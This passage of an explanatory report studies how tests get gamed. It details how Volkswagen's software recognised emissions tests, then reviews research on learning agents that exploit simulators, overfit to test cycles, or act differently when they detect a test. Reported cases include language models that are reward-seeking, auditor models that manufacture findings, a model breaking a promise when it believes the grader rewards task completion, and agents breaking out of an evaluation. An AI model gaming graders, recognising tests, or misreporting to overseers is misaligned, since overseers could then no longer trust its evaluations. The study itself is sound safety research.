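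These principles came from the Declaration, a public document, but what they required depended only on the model's interpretation. Courts and UN bodies have spent decades working out how rights apply and what to do when they conflict, and a one-line instruction includes none of their conclusions.

Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe an 84-page document, written mainly for Claude, that explains the reasons behind the values it sets out. Anthropic told Fortune that models need to apply broad principles in new situations "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Some fixed rules remain, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses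 the document to produce training data and rank responses, so it still affects what gets rewarded in training.

The new document depends less on official sources. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) points out that it never uses the term "human rights", although it covers privacy, equal treatment and the rule of law. It also omits rights that could matter to Claude's work, such as freedom of religion. Explaining the reasons may well help a model more than listing slogans. But outsiders could compare the old principles with the Declaration to see what the company had left out, and the new document gives them no external list to compare it with.

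### Hazard categories taken from regulations

Regulations can also supply a list of things to test. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) draws 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and checks whether models refuse harmful requests in each. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots on 12 categories of physical, non-physical and contextual hazards. Both benchmarks are intended for evaluating models, not for use as training rewards.

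They would also make poor rewards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for testing only single exchanges, reporting refusal rates without margins of error and not explaining what a score implies for real use. A model rewarded for refusing would do best by refusing everything, repeating the financial assistant's mistake on a larger scale. Developers can still train on a public benchmark. PrivaCI-Bench became training data three months after its release, and a model's score on a benchmark it trained on is weak evidence of how it handles new cases.

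### The EU's AI standards in late 2026

The AI Act is broad, and the EU relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail, but these standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two European standards bodies would have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the key standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. The recitals of a 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, on EUR-Lex, also mention the delay.

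The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the EU cited it in its Official Journal on 14 October. That citation triggers the legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for an organisation's quality management, covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An auditor can check whether a company has these procedures, but they don't limit what the model may say, so the standard contains nothing a designer could use to reward the model's answers. Further standards will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

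The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission has endorsed, also mostly covers what companies should do, such as documenting their models and assessing and reducing serious risks. The closest it comes to a reward is a commitment to prevent models from unlawfully reproducing copyrighted training material. A program could measure how much of an answer matches a protected text, but the code does not specify a limit, so the designer would have to choose one.

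### Precedents and open terms

Law's main advantage over a company's own rules is that legal decisions come with facts and public reasons. In one case in the Context Reasoner data, Meta's Irish subsidiary stored users' passwords without encryption. The GDPR mentions encryption as one possible safeguard but does not require it in every case, so the regulator had to decide what was appropriate. A grader that can consult that decision has something like a reference answer. Huang and colleagues found that having a reference answer helped every model they tested with one.

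But published decisions overrepresent violations. Regulators usually explain why they fined a company but seldom explain why they left one alone, which is partly why PrivaCI-Bench had to use privacy policies as its lawful examples. A model trained on such decisions gets many clear violations and few borderline lawful cases, so it may learn to forbid too much.

Open terms such as "reasonable" are even harder, because their meaning depends on the circumstances and changes over time. Security that was reasonable for a small shop in 2005 might be negligent for a hospital today. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers also have to choose whether the grader interprets a rule by its wording or its purpose.

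A program is a good enough grader for rules with clear answers, such as whether a cited statute exists. For terms that are open to interpretation, experts should write the rubric and regularly regrade a sample of the highest-reward answers, because answers that successfully trick the grader end up there. The designer also needs *oversight metrics*, which people monitor but deliberately keep out of the reward. Refusals, answer length and citations per answer are easy to count, and in these experiments each revealed a problem that did not show up in the reward.

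## How Volkswagen passed emissions tests with cars that polluted on the road

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars met the NOx limit during the test but emitted up to 40 times that limit in normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted how this happened in a statement of facts attached to its guilty plea, the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes a later independent analysis of the software.

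### A test with a published timetable

American regulators test a car on rollers, which let its wheels turn while it stands still. A driver follows a speed profile called FTP-75, which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres. The profile is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test. Manufacturers therefore know how fast the car will be going at every second.

The American limit for Volkswagen's cars was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or 43 milligrams per kilometre, about half the current European limit. In 2006 supervisors in engine development realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new standards and attract enough buyers. Engineers working under them instead wrote software to cheat the emissions test, an idea they borrowed from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi.

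In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that Audi's function was pure "cycle-beating" and that they could not use it in that form in the American cars. Other staff raised concerns with a more senior supervisor that autumn. According to the statement of facts, he decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

### How the software recognised a test

The software ran on an engine control unit made by Bosch. Contag and colleagues found that Bosch had written the code and that carmakers adjusted it by setting constants. They worked from the program and Bosch documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but key parts matched the code.

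The documents call the function that detects a test the "acoustic condition", as if it dealt with engine noise. In a version from 2009, it worked like this:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted temperatures ran from −50 to 140 °C, so almost any start qualified, except at high altitude.
2. If the checks succeeded, the car began in test mode, with its emission controls set to pass.
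3. The software then tracked how far the car had travelled and how long it had taken. It compared these figures with seven stored profiles, each giving a minimum and maximum distance for every moment of a drive.
4. Once the car strayed outside a profile, the software ruled that profile out for the rest of the drive. When it had ruled out all seven, it switched to road mode.

A car following FTP-75 has covered about 5.8 kilometres after 505 seconds. If a profile allowed between 5.5 and 6.1 kilometres at that point, a commuter who had already driven 8 kilometres would no longer match it. Few ordinary drives stay within such limits for long.

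The number of profiles grew from none in early versions to five in 2007, seven in 2009 and eventually ten. One of the later profiles was broad enough to match ten official test cycles, but a broad profile also matches more ordinary drives. Volkswagen therefore added a steering check. If the driver held the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, the software ruled out the broad profiles, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

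The software had to recognise every laboratory test, or the car could fail one. Wrongly detecting a test on the road was less serious, but it also caused trouble for Volkswagen. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They decided to start cars in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test, which it would do partly through the steering check. A supervisor approved the steering check in April 2013. Volkswagen later added it to customers' existing cars during maintenance, and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

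Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searched for the stored profiles automatically. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of roughly 900 versions of the software. At least one profile was active in 333 of those, and every profile was disabled in the other 73.

### What the software changed and what Volkswagen gained

In road mode, the software could alter fuel injection and make the engine recirculate less exhaust gas. Recirculation adds soot, which the particulate filter traps and burns off. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road reduced wear on the filter but increased NOx emissions.

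On the road, the software in Audi's larger, 3-litre engines injected less of the urea solution that removes NOx. The cars could therefore have a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the boot, and go further between services. The Department of Justice says the company considered both advantages important for selling the cars in America.

A reward with fixed weights makes the same tradeoff between NOx emissions and running costs on every drive. Volkswagen instead prioritized low NOx during regulators' tests and lower running costs when customers drove the cars.

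### The road study

After seeing European diesel cars exceed their emissions limits on the road, the International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars in America. The university proposed a budget of up to $194,000 with several options and was awarded about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars, labelled A, B and C. Cars A and B had the same 2-litre engine, but A stored its NOx in a catalyst called a trap, while B used urea. Car C was heavier, with a 3-litre engine and a urea system. The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

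The researchers fitted each car with portable analysers and drove it on up to five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. California's regulator also tested cars A and B on the rollers of its own certification laboratory. The table gives average NOx as a multiple of the American limit:

| Drive | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test on rollers | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not reported |
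| Motorway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| City, San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

No route average reached the 40 times that American authorities later quoted, although the statement of facts attributes that figure to this study.

The obvious innocent explanations do not account for these results. None of the cars reported a fault. The road tests began with warm engines, whereas the official test includes a cold start, which increases NOx emissions. On one official test of car B, the portable analyser read 15 milligrams per kilometre and the laboratory equipment read 18, so the analyser was not badly wrong. Burning soot out of the particulate filter raises NOx, but car A's emissions were 19% to 97% higher on runs when this happened, far too little to explain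 a factor of 35.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be using less urea so that drivers refilled it less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating. They also drove the car nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. Even on the road, it met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

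The researchers acknowledged that three cars are too few to judge a whole industry. But the small sample was enough to raise a serious question about these two models, because each had passed the official test and then failed by a wide margin on every route.

### From the study to the courts

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year they gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs that left the real cause hidden. Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers than on the road. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device two weeks later.

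The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the notice alleged that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that circumvented the emission standards. A second notice in November covered the 3-litre engines. Volkswagen denied that those engines had forbidden software, but within three weeks Audi admitted to the EPA that they did.

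Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars with false statements. It accepted a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.5 billion, in addition to about $11 billion for car owners and a fund to reduce NOx. American sentencing guidelines suggested a criminal fine of at least $17 billion, but prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation and credited the $11 billion. The court accepted the agreement, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017). The engineering firm IAV, which helped design the software, agreed to pay $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

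The American cars were a small part of the total. Volkswagen said in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Criminal cases in Germany took much longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison, one for four and a half years. The trial of the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, had opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

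### What the law calls a defeat device

American rules define a *defeat device* as a type of *auxiliary emission control device*, which is any part of the design that senses a condition such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. An auxiliary device is a defeat device if it makes those controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The rules make exceptions if the official test substantially includes those conditions, if the engine needs the device to start, if the vehicle needs it for protection against damage or accident, or if it operates only in emergency vehicles.

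The European definition, from a 2007 regulation, is almost the same, and so are its main exceptions. ICCT (2016) found that the two systems differed mainly in disclosure and punishment. An American applicant had to list and justify every auxiliary device before selling the car. Europe did not require comparable disclosure until 2016.

Neither definition requires the software to recognise a test or anyone to intend to cheat. In the early 1990s General Motors fixed a stalling problem in Cadillacs by enriching the fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, but the official test ran with the air conditioning off. The company paid $11 million and had to recall the cars, according to Contag and colleagues.

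In Europe, the exception for protecting the engine has caused the longest dispute. Many diesels reduce exhaust recirculation when the air is cold, and some do so on an ordinary autumn day. Manufacturers argue that recirculating cool exhaust leaves deposits that can clog valves and eventually damage the engine. The old European laboratory test ran at 20 to 30 °C, so it did not reveal the reduction.

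The Court of Justice of the European Union has mostly rejected this argument. In December 2020 it held that preventing clogging and wear doesn't count as protecting the engine from damage. In July 2022 it considered the software that Volkswagen had installed to replace the original cheat, which made recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The court held that this software was a defeat device, and that only an immediate risk of damage serious enough to endanger the driver could justify it. Even then, a device is illegal if it operates for most of the year under normal conditions.

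In August 2025 the court also ruled that a regulator's approval of a car does not free its manufacturer from liability to buyers. Other carmakers face claims over their diesels too, and a trial against Mercedes, Ford, Nissan, Renault, and Peugeot and Citroën opened in London in October 2025. The companies deny using illegal devices.

### From legal tuning to detecting the test

Companies can improve a test result in many ways, and most of them are less blatant than Volkswagen's:

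| Practice | Example | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Using test tolerances | Declaring CO2 emissions up to 4% below the measured figure, as the old European test allowed | Legal |
| Tuning to the test cycle | Optimising an engine for the gentle acceleration in the test | Legal, if the controls keep working elsewhere |
| Weakening controls outside test conditions | Reducing exhaust recirculation below 15 °C | Illegal unless an exception applies |
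| Detecting the test | Comparing distance and time with an official speed profile | Illegal |

The boundary between tuning and weakening the controls is hard to enforce. An engineer who spends a year tuning the engine at the speeds used in the test, and a week on all the others, hasn't switched anything off, but the car may still be clean at the tested speeds and dirty at others. The truck makers that settled with the EPA in 1998 had gone further, because their engines switched to a dirtier mode at motorway speeds.

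A timer can have much the same effect as test detection. Contag and colleagues examined software for the Fiat 500X and found that it cleaned the car's NOx trap less often after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European test lasted just under 20 minutes. Nearly every laboratory run would therefore end before the timer did, so the software did not need to identify the test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, and the description of this timer is consistent with that denial.

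Tests before and after the scandal provided evidence that diesels in general were dirtier on the road. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 recent diesel cars over more than 6,400 kilometres and found that NOx emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. After Volkswagen's admission, Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 models. About 90% exceeded the limit on the road, by an average factor of more than six, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Manufacturers mostly claimed that the software responsible fell under the exceptions, rather than hiding it.

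These results don't prove that 90% of models had illegal devices. Europe did not yet require a road test, so a car could comply with the law and still emit far more on the road. People breathed that extra pollution whether or not the car was legal.

### Official and real fuel consumption in Europe

Fuel consumption gives a longer record of test-cycle gaming, because drivers can measure it at the pump. Until 2017 European figures came from the New European Driving Cycle, a test of 1,180 seconds and 11 kilometres. The car stood still for a quarter of that time, which favoured systems that stop the engine at traffic lights. Acceleration was also gentle, scoring 0.15 on a standard measure, compared with 0.24 to 0.33 on the Californian routes in the road study.

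The International Council on Clean Transportation compared official figures with records from hundreds of thousands of drivers in its *From Laboratory to Road* series. The gap is how much more fuel the average new car used on the road than in the test:

| Year of new car | Gap |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2013 | 38% |
| 2014 | 40% |
| 2015 | 42% |
| 2016 | 42% |
| 2017 | 39% |

The figures come from successive editions that used somewhat different data, so the changes between years are approximate. At a gap of 42%, a car officially rated at 5.0 litres per 100 kilometres actually used 7.1.

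An unrealistic test alone would not explain why the gap grew, because the gap should have stayed roughly the same as long as the test did. Changes on the road, such as heavier use of air conditioning, may account for some of the growth, but the increase is too large for them to be a likely main cause. Over the same period, the European Union set binding CO2 targets for manufacturers, and several countries began to tax cars by their official CO2 emissions. These policies made better test results worth more money, and manufacturers learned how to get them.

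### Who benefits and who pays

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee questioned whether customers are the main victims when a company games a test. They used fuel records from Dutch drivers to measure the growing gap between cars' official and on-road fuel consumption, then simulated the car market to estimate who gained and lost from it.

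Gaming misleads buyers about fuel costs, so some choose the wrong car. But it also costs carmakers less than making cars more efficient, and competition leads them to pass part of the saving on through lower prices. Over a wide range of assumptions, Reynaert and Sallee found that buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost from the bad information, even when they believed the official figures.

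A car buyer can gain when the manufacturer games an emissions test, as an invented example shows. Suppose a CO2 rule requires technology that adds €1,500 to the price of a car and saves 750 litres of petrol over its life, worth €1,125. If the manufacturer games the test instead and passes on the whole saving, the buyer pays €1,500 less for the car and €1,125 more for petrol, and so is €375 better off than if the manufacturer had complied. The car also emits about 1.7 tonnes more CO2, which harms everyone else.

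The result depends on how much of the saving reaches buyers, and it comes from simulations rather than observed price cuts. It also concerns CO2 ratings, not Volkswagen's NOx. But the same reasoning applies even more strongly to NOx, because drivers save no fuel money by emitting less of it. NOx harms people who live near roads and downwind of them. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess NOx from Volkswagen's 2-litre cars in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths.

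Satisfied users are therefore weak evidence that a reward measures the right thing. Volkswagen's customers had cars that were pleasant to drive and seldom needed urea, but they had no way to notice the NOx the cars emitted.

### A workable limit and a recognisable test

The emissions test was weak because it ran the same way every time, in a setting that software could tell apart from a road by the angle of the steering wheel. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed Volkswagen's software, concluded in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that testing on rollers was no longer enough, and Europe has since added tests on public roads. Nothing in the case suggests that the NOx limit itself was a mistake. The cars could meet it when their emissions controls were fully on, although this had drawbacks that Volkswagen did not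 want to accept, and Car C came fairly close to it on most roads.

The case is weaker evidence about learning agents, because Volkswagen's engineers understood the test, argued about whether to cheat and deliberately wrote code to do it. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the legal term "defeat device" to AI but separates devices that people build from those that emerge in training. People built Volkswagen's, so it cannot show that training would produce one. It does show how little information is needed to recognize a test. Time, distance and steering angle are ordinary signals in a modern car, and a designer might give them to an agent without suspecting that they could reveal one.

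## How a learning agent comes to game a test nobody told it to game

A learning agent can get a misleading test result without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. The agent might exploit an error in the simulator or the metric, so that its score is wrong even under test conditions. It might fit the test cycle so closely that it does worse on other drives. Or it might behave differently when some cue suggests a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Designers need to know which problem they have, because a more accurate simulator won't help an agent that has only driven one cycle.

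### How a behaviour spreads during training

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours a language model will pick up in reinforcement learning. It considers GRPO, the method that compares several answers to one question. After each batch of training, the log-weight of a behaviour in the policy changes by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot p \cdot \bar{A}$$

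where $p$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage of those attempts, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 therefore gets the same push as a habit that appears in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.2. As the trick becomes more common, the push grows, until the trick is so common that it no longer beats the average. An exploit can stay rare for much of a training run and then spread quickly.

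Across 318 training runs, a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted its spread better than starting frequency alone. The formula is specific to GRPO, but other algorithms also reinforce actions that score better than expected. Neither the frequency nor the advantage depends on why the behaviour scored well or whether anyone wanted it.

### Exploiting an error in the simulator or the metric

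Even a simulator that is right on average can mislead an agent that searches widely. Suppose 100 engine settings all emit 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, and the simulated figure for each is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest simulated figure will be about 67, and training will favour that setting. With 10,000 such settings the lowest figure will be about 61, though the real car still emits 80. A safety margin that was wide enough when engineers compared a few dozen calibrations by hand may therefore be too narrow for an agent that tries thousands.

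An agent can learn to exploit errors in the metric in the same way, including when the metric is human judgement. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) cites the example of a simulated robot hand that was trained on human ratings to grasp an object. It learned a simpler movement that only looked like a grasp to the raters.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes two rewards that a language model learned to game. The model was trained as an auditor, to interrogate other models and uncover undesirable behaviours. One reward scored how concerning its findings were. The other scored its work on targets that had a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared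 two investigations of the same target worked better, but training also had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. Official inspections have the same weakness if the reward counts only the faults an inspector finds.

### Fitting the test cycle

An agent can also earn its score honestly and still do badly elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Getting the coin and running right earned the same reward during training, so training did not favour the behaviour its designers intended.

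A fixed driving cycle contains many coincidences of this kind. For example, a plug-in hybrid costs least to run if its battery runs out just as the drive ends, which normally requires knowing the length of the drive. An agent that always trains on the same cycle from the same starting charge can instead use the battery level to estimate how far through the cycle it is, and so learn when to start the engine. On a drive twice as long, the same strategy could empty the battery halfway through the trip.

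Hybrid vehicles are well suited to measuring the damage, because researchers often train an *energy manager*, which divides the work between engine and motor, on one official driving cycle and test it on others. They can also calculate the best possible result for each cycle, using dynamic programming with the whole drive known in advance. Comparing an agent with that optimum accounts for some cycles taking more energy than others.

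*Mixed-Integer Optimal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides the most detailed comparison. The researchers trained four algorithms to control a simulated five-tonne hybrid truck on a Chinese cycle for light trucks, then tested them on three cycles they had never driven. The table shows how much more each agent's driving cost than the optimum, counting fuel, electricity and penalties for gear and clutch changes:

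| Algorithm | Chinese cycle (training) | Japanese cycle | American cycle | Worldwide cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3AQ | 4.7% | 3.6% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Rainbow | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| DDAQ | 8.1% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 21.3% |
| PATD3 | 9.7% | 22.6% | 15.9% | 4.0% |

(For the American cycle, the costs printed in the paper imply gaps up to about 0.7 points larger than the percentages it reports.)

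Two of the four algorithms generalised well. TD3AQ, the researchers' own algorithm, came closer to the optimum on two of the new cycles than on the one it had trained on, and Rainbow hardly changed. The other two sometimes did more than twice as badly. This was hard to predict from the training cycle, where all four were within five points of each other. Testing on one extra cycle would not have been enough, because PATD3 did very well on the worldwide cycle and terribly on the Japanese one, while DDAQ had its worst result on the worldwide cycle.

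On new driving cycles, the agents' compliance with limits held up less well than their costs. The reward penalised excessive motor torque and shaft speed. Together, the four agents broke these limits three times on the training cycle, never on the Japanese cycle, 10 times on the worldwide cycle and 207 times on the American one. PATD3 accounted for 140 of those 207, and even TD3AQ for 16. The researchers blame reinforcement learning's inability to enforce hard constraints during training. An agent also learns to respect a limit only in situations where training takes it near that limit, and a new cycle creates new situations. When a reward is based on a legal limit, breaking that limit matters more than a difference of a few per cent in fuel use.

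Other studies found moderate or negligible losses. The agent in *Plug-in Hybrid Electric Vehicle Energy Management with Clutch Engagement Control* (2023) cost 3.9% more than the optimum in its main test, which began with a low charge. On two new driving cycles, also with a low charge, the gap was 4.3% to 10.1%. The agent still beat the usual simple rule, which runs on the battery until it is low and then holds the charge steady. That rule was up to 16.3% above the optimum.

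In *Towards Optimal Energy Management Strategy for Hybrid Electric Vehicle with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wedernikow and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the European approval cycle, where they used about 5% less energy than a rule-based strategy in both a BMW i3 and a Toyota Prius. On an American motorway cycle, the agents used about 3% less in the BMW and 4% less in the Toyota. The smaller savings might be a sign of overfitting, but steady motorway driving may also leave less energy to save, and we can't tell without an optimum for comparison. Wu and colleagues warn that training on one cycle can cause overfitting, and suggest generating random cycles by cropping, joining and adding noise to the standard ones.

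So training on one cycle does not always produce a specialist. According to *Adaptive Energy Management for Real Driving Conditions via Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2020), fuel consumption may even rise when a strategy doesn't match the drive. These experiments probably understate the problem for emissions, because they only compare official speed profiles in simulation, and the truck study assumed a flat road. None of their rewards included NOx, which depends heavily on how warm the catalyst is. The diesel agent trained at RWTH Aachen on one 431-second stretch of the European cycle might fare better or worse than the hybrids.

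It is still hard to predict which coincidence an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive generalisation. If that holds for vehicles, an agent is more likely to rely on an obvious signal such as speed than on a subtle one, but what is salient to a neural network may not be obvious to its designer.

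### Recognising the test

An overfitted agent does badly on unfamiliar drives because it never learned to do better, whereas an agent that recognises the test has learned to do well but does so only during the test. A designer can accidentally create the conditions for this second behaviour.

The invented engine from earlier could emit up to 6 grams of NOx per drive and burned more fuel on cleaner settings. Suppose half its training drives follow the official cycle, with a very steep penalty above the legal 1.86 grams. The other half are ordinary drives on which the reward covers only fuel, since the limit applies to the official test. If the agent can't tell the two apart, it emits 1.86 grams every time and burns 19.4 grams of extra fuel per drive. If some input lets it recognise the test, it can emit 1.86 grams on the cycle and 6 grams elsewhere, which reduces the extra fuel to 12.7 grams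 on average. Because recognising the test saves an average of 6.7 grams of fuel per drive, training will reinforce any response to steering angle, or to anything else that separates the two, and the agent will end up behaving like Volkswagen's software even though each part of the reward looked reasonable.

Something similar happened with programs much simpler than a neural network. Kovařík and colleagues mention the case briefly, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes it in more detail. The programs were *digital organisms*, short pieces of code that copy themselves with random mutations and compete for computing time. Charles Ofria wanted to study how they coped with mutations without letting them evolve to replicate faster. So whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment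 and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants had stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. He changed the test to supply the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to use their faster method only some of the time. One that used it half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then outgrow the others. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and removing organisms that outpaced their ancestors there.

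Deletion left behind the organisms whose code happened to respond to the inputs in a way that let them survive, though none of them knew they were in a test. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to weeds that evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. They argue that evaluators should plan for such behaviour whether or not the system reasons about deception, and show how much it weakens ordinary test results.

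In their example, a company starts with even odds that its coding assistant is bad, meaning that it writes insecure code. If a bad assistant did so at random in 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the chance that this one is bad to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a bad assistant can recognise every test, it passes all 1,000 as a good one would, so the odds stay even.

### Language models and their graders

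Language models can pick up far more cues than an engine controller, including written descriptions of how developers train and grade them. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its users give the same answers whenever the grader and users agree. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed their graders rewarded.

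The experiments started with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a compact expression. One copy of a model was trained on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and style guides, in which the grader prefers compact expressions and users prefer loops. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses compact expressions than the second. If the first copy uses them in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

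The researchers measured the gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, but it changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and developers, or between either of them and an invented European law.

A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The figures, from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), show how often the model broke its promise:

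| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time even before training on any documents. The 9% figure is therefore more informative, because it shows that a belief about grading was enough to make a mostly dishonest model look honest. Such a model would probably pass a compliance test if it expected the test to reward honesty.

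The method has some support. On a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified version. But the results cover only a few kinds of task and an unreleased model without the safety training that normally follows. The strength of the trend also varied between tests, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader.

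In December 2026, a researcher writing as vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This doesn't refute the original finding, because it was one person's course project and Olmo probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3. But it weakens the claim that reinforcement learning generally turns models into reward-seekers.

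Other evidence shows that models consider grading without being told to. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken out of an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how it was scored.

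Researchers have begun to work out when training should favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, provided there is enough variety.

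A rough calculation with the Beam formula shows why. Suppose a trick that works in only one training environment appears in 1% of attempts there, and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards appears in 0.1% of attempts in every environment. Suppose also that both have the same advantage. With 5 equally common environments, the trick appears where it works in 0.2% of all attempts, so it spreads faster than the general strategy. With 100 environments, that share falls to 0.01%, and the general strategy spreads ten times as fast as the trick.

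Varied training is the obvious way to prevent overfitting to one driving cycle, but it may also teach some agents to game graders in general. This is not a serious risk for an engine controller, which receives speeds and temperatures and has no way to represent a grader, so random driving cycles should help it. A language model trained on hundreds of different compliance tests might learn the rules behind them, or it might learn to work out what compliance graders reward, and its scores on those tests would look much the same either way.

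### Whether an overfitted agent has a defeat device

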